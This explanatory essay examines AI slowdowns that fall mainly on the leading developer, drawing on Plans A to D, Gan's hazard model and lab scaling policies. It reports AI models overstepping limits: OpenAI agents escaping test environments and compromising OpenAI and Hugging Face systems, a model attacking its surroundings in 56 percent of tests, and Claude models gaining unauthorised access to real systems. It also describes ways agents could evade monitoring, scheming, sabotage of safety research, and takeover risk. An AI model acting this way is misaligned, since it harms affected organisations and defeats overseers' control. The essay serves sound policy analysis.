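# AI slowdowns that fall mainly on the leading developer

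## What an uneven slowdown is and why its value is disputed

An uneven slowdown is a measure that slows the leading AI developer more than the developers behind it. A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Some researchers, company leaders and politicians want these companies to slow down because they fear that the systems will become dangerous before anyone has learned to control them. A company can stop training new models, a government can cap the computing power that developers use, and several governments can agree on a pause. Few such measures would slow every developer equally. People who share the fear disagree about whether an uneven slowdown makes the world safer.

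The frontier is the highest capability that any developer has reached, including in unreleased models. The leader is the developer at the frontier, and a follower is a developer behind it that is still advancing. The leader's lead, or margin, is the number of months since it had the follower's current capability. The capability gap is the difference in capability between the two at a given moment, and it can change while the lead stays the same. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put the doubling time for the length of task that AI can reliably complete at roughly four months, down from seven. With a six-month lead, the leader's systems can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as the follower's at the older rate, and about 2.8 times as long at the newer one.

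Suppose a leader six months ahead stops for six months while its rival continues at its old speed. When the leader resumes, the two are level. Nobody has advanced the frontier in the meantime, so every further capability arrives six months later than it would have. This postponement is the global frontier delay, or how much later the first developer anywhere reaches a given capability because of the slowdown. Running at half speed for a year would also erase the lead and delay the frontier by six months. If the leader stopped for a seventh month, the delay would not grow, because the rival would by then be setting the frontier.

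The example assumes that the rival's speed does not depend on the leader's. In practice, the catch-up time, which is how many months a follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped today, can be longer or shorter than the lead. Apart from this complication, both sides can accept every number in the example. They disagree about whether to care about the six months of lead that are lost or the six months of delay that are gained.

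### The lead as a stock of time

A developer with a six-month lead can pause once, for up to six months, and still be first. On the first view, the leader should use that time for safety work, and should use it late. Researchers can then test their safeguards on models that closely resemble the dangerous ones, and they know better what they are guarding against. In his 2023 post *How to think about slowing AI*, Zach Stein-Perlman called the period near critical systems but before their deployment "crunch time", and valued extra time then above extra time earlier. A leader that pauses too soon uses up its lead when the time is least useful. It cannot pause again later, because another developer would take the lead and the slowed company's precautions would no longer apply to the systems that matter.

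Stein-Perlman applied this reasoning even to a joint slowdown by all the leading labs. He rated one as "great" during crunch time but "bad" if it came immediately, because an early slowdown would use up their lead over everyone else.

The view also rests on a claim about who takes over. Criticism, voluntary pledges and appeals to conscience work best on developers who are already listening, so the careful slow down and the careless inherit the frontier. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risk, makes this case: if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. An appendix treats the lead quite literally as a budget. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and no competitor is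 close, it will delay development until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. (It adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.)

### The date as the thing that counts

The opposing view is that a system beyond human control would endanger everyone, whichever company trained it, so the time left before the first such system exists is what matters. Safety researchers outside the leading company, legislators and the people who defend computer networks all use that time. A leading company that protects its lead by developing AI quickly leaves them less of it, and the lead helps nobody unless the company eventually stops and uses it.

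Continuing to scale may not even preserve the leader's margin. The post *If bad guys don't pause, do you* argues that when the "good guys" keep scaling to offer a safer version of the most advanced AI, the "bad guys" learn from them and arrive sooner than they otherwise would have. This is called diffusion, the progress that a follower gets from the leader through publications, copied outputs, hired staff or theft. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google published it in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. Where diffusion is strong, stopping the leader also slows the followers, so the overall delay is longer than the simple example suggests.

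Another argument questions whether there is a race worth winning. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, described a game in which two players each choose whether to build. A player who builds loses one unit, and a player who builds alone also takes ten from the other. This is an ordinary arms race, in which building is the better choice whatever the rival does. Grace then added a chance that building by either player destroys everything, in which case each player loses ten. If that chance is 50%, the best move is to do whatever the rival does. Her payoffs imply that this holds between 45% and 90%, and that a player should always build below that range and never build above it. Grace says she made the payoffs up, so the thresholds should not be read as estimates. The game still shows that a rival's racing is not a sufficient reason to race, because the best choice also depends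 on how likely disaster is.

That likelihood depends heavily on how difficult alignment is, that is, how hard it is to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. If a few months of concentrated work near the end would be enough, a careful leader's lead could decide the outcome, and wasting it would be a grave mistake. If the work takes many years, no such lead would be long enough, and only a delay that holds everyone back would help. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) considers a wide range of periods, from ten years for a plan built on strong international cooperation, to one to three years where the US government secures the time, to two to nine months where a single company has only its own lead to use.

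### From the pause debate to the summer of 2026

The objection to uneven slowdowns predates the public debate about pausing AI. Grace responded to it in December 2022, before an open letter called for a pause in March 2023. In the version she took from the writer Scott Alexander, efforts to slow AI would fall disproportionately on the United States and discourage the friendliest companies, and reckless developers would build advanced AI first. In his 2023 post for an online debate week about pausing, Stein-Perlman opposed an American moratorium. He thought a short one would delay dangerous AI slightly, make progress faster for a while after it ended, and increase the number of leading labs outside the United States.

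At that point some companies were still willing to promise restraint on their own. In its first scaling policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Its main justification was that it faced a collective action problem, because the danger depends on what every frontier developer does and a company that slowed alone would fall behind.

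In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that slowing AI development would probably be good if it could be done effectively, and that it would expect to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It added that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only let the least cautious developers catch up. One developer could pause alone immediately, but Anthropic wrote that this "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation it thought was missing.

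The post *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* reported that many readers took this for lip service, though its author found the reasoning plausible. Arguably, a company that gave up its position would also start exactly the deliberation Anthropic wants, since a warning is more credible from someone who has given something up to make it. A second essay in Lawfare pointed to a different weakness: each lab may believe that it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. They cannot all be right, and the first position holds only if the lab actually in the lead is.

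Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, turned the argument around. Let the lab with the top-ranked model agree not to use it for frontier research, he proposed, and give everyone else access. By definition the frontier then stands still. (It does so only until somebody overtakes that lab with the help of its own model, and Howard does not himself want a slowdown.)

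By late July, the view that nobody can slow AI development alone had become close to the industry's official position. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarized as saying that no single company or country can slow development by itself. Pacing means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than is possible, through partial limits or a pause. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported experts' explanation that a company that slowed on its own would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals, so the labs want a neutral party to hold them all to the same rules at the same time. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that he had discussed the need for pacing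 with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". Two days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a halt, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported both statements.

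### Two races

Bessent's argument resembles the one the companies make, but he worries about losing the frontier to China, while Anthropic worries about losing it to any less careful developer, wherever that developer is. As long as OpenAI or Google stays ahead of the Chinese companies, Bessent's reasoning gives Anthropic no reason to refuse to stop alone. Anthropic's reasoning counts against a law that binds every American developer only if the less careful rival is abroad. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, points out that the word "China" never appears in the company's discussion, although he thinks a global pause is out of reach without Beijing.

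The same measure can be even in one race and uneven in the other. Suppose that the American leader is two months ahead of its nearest American rival and eight months ahead of the best Chinese developer, and that everyone who keeps working advances at the same speed. These are the positions after a six-month stop:

| Who stops | Leader against its American rival | United States against China | Global frontier delay |
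|---|---|---|---|
| The leader alone | 4 months behind | 6 months ahead | 2 months |
| Both American developers | 2 months ahead | 2 months ahead | 6 months |
| All three | 2 months ahead | 8 months ahead | 6 months |

A law that stops both American developers is a common rule in the company race because it limits everyone in it, but in the country race it is an uneven slowdown that uses up six months of the eight-month lead. Conversely, if Washington and Beijing each agreed to halt only their own top developer, the deal might be even between the countries but change the order of developers within each.

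A government can impose a common rule on the companies under its jurisdiction, but the United States and China would have to agree on one and check each other's compliance. The stakes also differ, and officials discussing the race between countries talk less about accidents than about power. In June, Bessent called China getting ahead America's biggest AI risk, according to *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026). In an article on Senator Banks's website, Congressman Brian Mast argued that even a six-day lead matters, because a country can use it to find and fix holes in its own systems before an adversary has the same tool (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). For someone with that concern, a lead is worth having even if it produces no alignment work. The argument that an uncontrolled system would threaten both countries addresses only part of that concern.

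Grace replied that if the United States would restrain its developers were it not for China, then China is well placed to propose that both slow down. So far the two governments have agreed on much less. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that, a week after ruling out a pause, Bessent said Washington was open to discussing shared risks. Later that month Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up an alert system for AI incidents, though Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. By 10 November, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would leave each country free to develop the models as fast as it likes.

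## How months of lead can be turned into safety

To turn its lead into safety, the leading developer has to stop or slow its capability research near the level where its systems become dangerous, and move the freed computing power and staff to safety research. Its strongest models can do much of that research. It then has to resume capability research before a rival catches up.

The extra resources may improve safety less than their size suggests. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a lab that normally uses half of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and the rest for serving customers. If the lab stops capability research and gives that half to safety, safety research gets eleven times as much computing power, but the lab learns only 2.16 times as fast. Gan assumes that half of what the lab normally learns needs no dedicated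 computing power (for example, what it learns by studying models already in use) and that the other half grows with the square root of the computing power. However, waiting reduces the share of computing power that capability research needs when it resumes. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so a lab that resumes after a year can follow its original schedule, twelve months late, with an eighth of its computing power instead of half.

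The alignment roadmap that accompanies *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down, describes how researchers would use the time. They would build monitoring and access limits that should hold even against a model trying to get around them, then attack these defences themselves. They would train models to misbehave on purpose and look for remedies that might also work on models that misbehave without such training. They would also write tests of how a model behaves on the work they plan to trust it with, train it on some of them, and hold back others to check whether the good behaviour carries over. A known weakness of these tests is that a scheming model, one that hides its real aims from its developers, could also pass them, which is why the deliberately misbehaving models matter.

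Using strong models as researchers has a similar weakness. A misaligned model has a reason to sabotage safety research, and if it helps train its successor, it could give the successor its own goals. The roadmap ranks these two dangers above all others a company has to guard against while humans are still in charge.

### Plans A to D

How much of this work a developer can finish depends on how much time it has. Greenblatt sorts the possibilities by how much political will exists:

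| Plan | Who makes the time | Time for safety work | What it could achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Extensive safety research during a slow, controlled takeoff |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | A focused safety effort |
| C | The leading company alone | 2 to 9 months | Hurried alignment work, then a quick handover to AI |
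| D | A small team inside a company that keeps racing | Almost none | Some useful research, and preparation for a handover that might be safe |

The handover in Plans C and D is when people let AI systems run AI development, including the work of making later systems safe. Plan C's handover may be "janky". In Plan E, hardly anyone makes an effort, and the best remaining option is to build political will. Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgments, and the plans differ in much more than time, so the gap between the estimates does not measure the value of extra months.

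Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, uses the same four letters and explains where the time would come from. In Plan B, which he also calls "burn the lead", the US government builds a lead of at least a year by working with AI projects that cooperate and sabotaging those that do not, including Chinese ones. It would then use the lead for alignment research done largely by AI. In Plan C, companies that are somewhat worried about alignment gather as much computing power as they can and go faster now so that they have time to use later. Because the speeding up comes first, anyone who doubts that the companies will ever use that time has reason to dislike this plan.

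Marsh expects Plan A to carry at most half the existential risk of Plan B, partly because a government-backed race with China could end in war. But he thinks A is the least likely of the four plans and C or D the most likely. Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into improving Plans C and D. Both therefore spend much of their attention on what a company could do with a few months, though they would prefer ten years.

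### When a single company should stop

The roadmap covers Plan C in detail, assuming that a responsible company leads by one to twelve months and is willing to sacrifice a lot for safety. The roadmap recommends that this company keep scaling until its models are capable enough that people could hand AI development over to them if the models were also trustworthy. At a minimum, the models would need to be able to automate AI research and the accompanying technical safety work. The company should then stop making its models more generally capable and spend most of its lead making them trustworthy and good at safety research.

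The reasoning is that the later a company stops, the more its models can speed up the safety work. Going beyond this level helps less, because humans have to understand the research before they can rely on it, and smarter models do not make humans faster. The company should keep part of its lead, because the AI systems that take over will also need time to proceed carefully while rivals approach.

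The company might stop earlier in three circumstances. With a large lead, it could pause earlier and still have enough time at the handover level. If its methods for controlling models look likely to fail before that level, it could also stop early, though the roadmap tends to favour accepting some risk of losing control along the way in exchange for more time at the handover level. And if the company's security is poor, so that Chinese progress comes mostly from leaked models and algorithms, it gives up almost none of its lead by slowing early, because the follower slows too. American companies might then do best to advance only as fast as China would by itself.

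This is a more detailed version of an idea from 2023, which Scott Alexander called the "surgical pause" in *Pause For Thought*, his Astral Codex Ten summary of a debate about pausing AI. Most of the debaters thought an immediate six-month pause for everyone was pointless. Companies needed about that long to prepare their next big models anyway, and hardware would keep improving, so AI might advance in one jump when the pause ended. A surgical pause would instead come just before dangerous AI and last almost as long as the lead. If China is two years behind, Alexander wrote, the right length seems to be 1.9999 years. In theory, a single leading lab could do this without anyone else's agreement, and some labs had promised to.

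Alexander himself pointed out that a lab may not know when it is on the verge of dangerous AI or how long its lead is. A lab that thinks it is six months ahead but is only three months ahead will end a six-month pause three months behind. Proponents therefore advise labs to allow for both uncertainties by stopping and resuming sooner than their best guesses suggest. This caution uses up part of the lead before the pause has improved safety.

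### What a month is worth in Gan's model

Gan's model puts these trade-offs into equations. It covers the takeoff period, the stretch from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field, which lasts 18 months at full speed. A second paper, Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a rival country to the same model. Hazard is the chance per month of an AI catastrophe, given that none has happened yet:

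hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is what Gan calls state hazard, the monthly danger of using a system of a given capability. The term k × speed is step hazard, the danger of moving to a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. Both h and k rise as AI becomes more capable. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which grows by 0.086 a month while the lab devotes its usual 5 percent of computing power to safety. Each month of this research cuts all later hazard by about 8 percent, because e^(−0.086) is about 0.92.

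Monthly hazards add up over the takeoff period to a total H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed H is about 1.39, which gives 75 percent. If the lab pauses at the start of the takeoff period and afterwards repeats the path it would have followed, Gan's formulas give these results:

| Pause | Later hazard multiplied by | Probability of catastrophe | Multiplier if capability computing moves to safety | Probability of catastrophe in that case |
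|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 75% | 1 | 75% |
| 3 months | 0.77 | 66% | 0.57 | 55% |
| 6 months | 0.60 | 57% | 0.33 | 37% |
| 12 months | 0.36 | 40% | 0.11 | 15% |

On these numbers, a six-month lead is very valuable, and about twice as valuable if the lab moves its computing power to safety work during the pause instead of merely stopping.

The inputs are assumptions, however, and Gan describes them as an illustrative scenario. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the 40 percent all come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2040*. The 40 percent was the group's guess about a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan treats that system as equivalent to a year's pause and works backwards to the research productivity that would produce 40 percent. The 40 percent in the table is therefore an input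 to his model, and the other reductions follow from it. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the danger. If the research is half as productive as he assumes, a year multiplies later hazard by 0.60, the same as six months in the table.

The starting risk is also disputed. Gan cites forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gives 5 to 10 percent.

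### Early months and late months

In the basic version of Gan's model, the best time to use the lead for a pause is the very start of the takeoff period, rather than later. Gan values each month of a short pause as the knowledge it adds times the hazard still ahead, minus the hazard of holding the current system for that month. At the start, that is 0.086 × 1.39 − 0.002, or about 0.117 of total hazard saved. The value falls throughout the period, because less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce and the system the lab is holding becomes more dangerous. It turns negative at month 15.9.

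Two assumptions produce this result. A month of safety research teaches the lab as much on a weak model as on a strong one, and everything learned from the weak model still works on the strong one. These are exactly the points that supporters of a late pause dispute, so Gan relaxes both, for a twelve-month pause with the capability computing moved to safety:

- If research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff period, the best start is still month 0.
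- If half of the early knowledge stops being useful by then, the best start moves to month 2.1, with almost no gain from waiting.
- If both are true, the best start is month 9.2. The pause then lowers the probability of catastrophe by 47.9 points instead of 44.8.

So waiting can be right, but in this example it improves on an immediate pause by only about three points. A steeper rise in productivity would favour waiting more, and the roadmap plainly aims for large gains from AI researchers. A longer takeoff period can also favour waiting. When Gan doubles it to 36 months in the version with a rival, the best start for a pause moves from month 0 to month 14.8, even with no steeper rise in productivity.

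The 2023 debate over a pause offers a little evidence on whether early knowledge lasts. According to Astral Codex Ten, Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause, thought that armchair research done before there were interesting models had trapped the field in ideas that were worse than nothing. Daniel Filan replied that the best-known example, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, got some things right and even anticipated roughly where alignment research was heading. Neither was discussing work on today's models, which are presumably a better guide to their successors than no models at all. I expect some but not all of what is learned from today's models to apply to later ones, and the answer to the timing question depends on how much.

 

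A pause that starts too late does more harm than good, because it prolongs everyone's exposure to a system that is already risky and leaves little later danger for the knowledge gained during the pause to reduce. In the 18-month scenario, capability passes its halfway point at month 15.1, and three quarters of the danger falls in the remaining three months. A pause becomes harmful after month 15.9 if the safety budget stays unchanged, and after month 16.7 if the capability computing is moved to safety. A lab that waited for the halfway point would therefore have between three and seven weeks to start a pause that helps. This depends on Gan's assumption that the danger ends with the takeoff period. If it continues afterwards, knowledge gained late protects the years that follow, and a late pause can still be worthwhile.

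Slowing down can also add danger if safety research is useless. Gan considers a lab that cuts capability research from 50 percent of its computing power to 7.7 percent, which stretches the takeoff period from 18 months to 30. In that case, the probability of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab takes all the same steps but spends longer at each level.

### If alignment takes years

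Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2040*, doubts that months are enough. He said in an interview that alignment would probably take more than a year and that he was not sure even a decade would be enough (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). His main reason is that the worst failures can stay hidden. A misaligned model that understands its situation can behave well until it no longer needs to, so researchers cannot rely on finding and fixing each fault. He also expects developers to halt several times on the way to superintelligence, sometimes to restart a training run with a different design, and he thinks safety measures will take time too.

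Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone would probably need more than ten years, while a billion AI researchers working at a hundred times human speed might finish in a few years. But those AI researchers would already have to be honest and cooperative, and a large part of the lead's purpose is to produce such systems.

Gan's calibration is more hopeful, but it also has limits. Suppose a regulator wants the hazard to stay below about 5 percent a month until the end of the takeoff period. Safety knowledge then has to cut the final system's hazard about 57-fold, which takes at least 17.2 months even if the lab devotes all its computing power to safety research. The lab can spread this work over the pause and the 18 months of development, so a six-month lead gives it 24 months. If safety research is less than about 72 percent as productive as Gan assumes, 24 months is too short whatever the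 lab does. With a year of lead, the threshold is 57 percent. Both thresholds would be higher in practice, because these figures leave no computing power for development.

How much a short pause helps depends on the form of the equation as much as on the numbers. In Gan's model, every month of research removes the same share of the remaining danger, so even a short pause helps. Kokotajlo describes a problem that researchers might not solve until near the end. If such a problem takes ten years, three months of work could leave the risk almost unchanged. Even the roadmap, which was written for a company with one to twelve months of lead, describes an AI takeover as arguably the most likely outcome of its plan.

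They do suggest another use for the months, which is to gain more time. A company could set its models to work on tools for verifying an international agreement, or on demonstrations that persuade governments of the danger. If that moved the world from Plan C to Plan B or Plan A, a short lead would have gained years. A company could also stop altogether and offer its safety research to whoever overtakes it. But the new leader might not use the research, and according to the roadmap, company executives are very unlikely to agree to this.

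## Whether leading developers have spent their leads on safety

Plans to spend a lead on safety assume that the leader will stop when the plan requires it. Past conduct is some evidence of whether it would, but a company spends its lead only by slowing development, not by delaying a release. The frontier includes unreleased models, so a company can withhold a finished model for months, train the next one meanwhile, and lose none of its lead. The lead may even grow, because rivals cannot copy the outputs of a model they cannot use.

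| Model | What the company delayed | For how long | Did it announce a stop to training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first Claude (2022) | Public release | About a year | No |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 (2022–23) | Public release | About 7 months | No |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | General release | About 2 months, until a model of the same class came out | No |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its successors (2026) | Training runs and parts of the release | 2 weeks for some training, longer for the largest run | Yes, a partial one |

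### Delayed releases

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public, as it explained a year later in *Core Views on AI Safety*. While holding Claude back, it published Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and won the users that Anthropic might have had. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had become smaller. The hold therefore ended because competitors had caught up, not because the research had reached a goal. Any lead over OpenAI's unreleased models was also short, since OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022.

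OpenAI kept GPT-4 from the public until March 2023. According to the system card it published with the model, it spent the time testing for dangerous abilities, asking outside experts to attack the model, and training it to refuse harmful requests. It also hired forecasters to predict how the launch would affect the race. They thought waiting another six months would make the launch speed up the race less, but OpenAI did not wait. By then, Microsoft had been running GPT-4 in Bing for five weeks, and OpenAI had released ChatGPT, built on an older model, while it was still withholding GPT-4. Releasing ChatGPT probably sped up the race far more than withholding GPT-4 slowed it.

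In 2025 The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The Financial Times had reported that the time some testers were given had fallen from months to days.

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because it was unusually good at exploiting software flaws. In April 2026 it gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software first. The research group Epoch AI estimated in June that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of trend. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

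The restriction gave defenders about two extra months. It does not seem to have slowed Anthropic's development, because the company had another model of that class ready when they ended. In September, OpenAI similarly released Astra to businesses first so that they could fix vulnerabilities, as Semafor reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). By then OpenAI was saying that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models.

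### The training pause of summer 2026

OpenAI delayed development after its agents broke out of their test environments. Between May and July 2026, the agents got around network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July.

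OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results.) OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August. It released Astra six days after the restart.

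OpenAI used the two-week pause to isolate its training environments from the internet, extend its monitoring, and apply its alignment techniques at more stages of training. Safety and alignment work moved into the new environments first. In OpenAI's own later tests, run without its production safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI credits Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, some of which changed the earliest stage of training, so the pause cannot explain much of the difference.

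The pause shows that a leading company can stop valuable training at short notice. It is weaker evidence that a company would carry out a plan like Greenblatt's Plan C, in which the leader uses most of a lead of several months to work on alignment. OpenAI was responding to an accident, smaller training runs continued, and much of the work was repairing defences that had already failed. OpenAI also may not have had a lead, since Semafor described it in September as striving to regain the initiative.

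Anthropic responded to OpenAI's disclosure by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that it found three cases, later four, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also disclosed that the company delayed training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

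In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The company's 2022 decision to hold back Claude fits that description. But a commercial lead consists of customers and sales, which a developer can give up without losing any of its lead in capability.

### Promises to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted by PC Gamer, if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. A footnote in the October 2024 version had already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones.

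In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, the promise to delay development when the company is clearly ahead with a highly capable model holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The policy also covers two other cases:

- **If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures**, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and will delay until it does.
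- **If a competitor merely has a better safeguard** that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up but will not necessarily delay.

None of these commitments applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation people have in mind when they worry about uneven slowdowns. Anthropic may still pause then, but it has not promised to.

The commitment for a clear lead may also be hard to trigger. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic may be near the second condition. The independent evaluator METR spent 11 weeks examining the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to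 Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and, tentatively, that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

That estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis and falling to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models. It also covers well-defined tasks, while the policy refers to AI capabilities as a whole. Even if Anthropic met this condition, it would need clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a comparable model, which would be hard to find with OpenAI so close. In practice, the policy commits Anthropic to use a lead for safety only if the lead is large.

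OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, requires safeguards during development if a model reaches the "Critical" level of danger, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. This was the level at issue with Astra in August. If a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The earlier version, from December 2023, allowed further development only if a model's risk was below Critical after safeguards. In May 2026, OpenAI described the framework as still the foundation of its approach, and in August it promised to update it.

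Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has changed in a similar direction. Under the first version, from May 2024, the company would put development or deployment on hold, or add further protocols, if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready. In the February 2025 version, DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations "across the field adopt similar protocols".

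OpenAI also has an older promise to help a rival that is ahead. In its 2018 charter, it wrote that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This would be valuable to a careful leader, because its nearest rival would stop competing and its lead would become much longer. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival qualifies, and it planned to work out the details case by case. It still competes with Anthropic, although Anthropic was founded on safety concerns and Amodei wrote in June that powerful AI was likely within a year or two if current trends continued.

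### Computing power and outside reviews

A company that was using its lead to improve safety would presumably devote a good deal of its computing power to safety research. Gan's model assumes a share of 5 percent in normal times, but the leading companies have published little that would confirm or correct this figure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing the risks and informing the public about them, but that phrase is too vague to show how much.

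The best-known specific pledge came from OpenAI, which promised in July 2023 to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years, to a team working on aligning superintelligent systems. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received anything close to that share. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month.

In August 2026 OpenAI gave a different 20 percent figure, estimating that monitoring its models takes about a fifth as much computing power as running them. That is a significant amount, and it grows with use. Monitoring makes today's models safer to operate, but it does not by itself produce the knowledge needed to align much stronger ones.

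METR's reviews in October 2026 give a better idea of what the companies had achieved. One examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If limited ability keeps the risk low, that protection will weaken as models become more capable.

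For the other review, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring system OpenAI was using as of 21 July. When the review began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement in August, which said its monitoring had focused especially on frontier reinforcement learning runs, unless the two accounts refer to different systems or dates. OpenAI also said in the statement that it now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning runs that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

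Monitoring training runs is a fairly basic precaution, and OpenAI did not need a long pause to introduce it. OpenAI did so only after the break-in, which suggests that the company had not been using whatever time it had to address the danger in advance.

### Spending the lead or saving it

A sceptic would read this record as showing that companies use their leads to build products and the next model. Anthropic sped up in the same year that it removed its promise to pause, and AP (2026) reported METR's finding as an acceleration amid calls for a slowdown. A long pause would also put at risk the revenue that companies need to meet their computing commitments. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz described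 observers who now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but not one that would much interfere with its business plans.

The charitable reading is that leading developers are saving their leads for a more dangerous stage. If so, their failure to stop earlier is not evidence of bad faith, because an early stop would have wasted the time. Amodei argues that a lead does more than make a pause possible, because a successful company can draw others towards safer practices, for example when job candidates tell rival companies that they chose Anthropic because of a particular policy. He writes that a company has more of this influence when it is ahead, though he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. The limited release of Astra, a few months after that of Mythos, is at least consistent with such influence.

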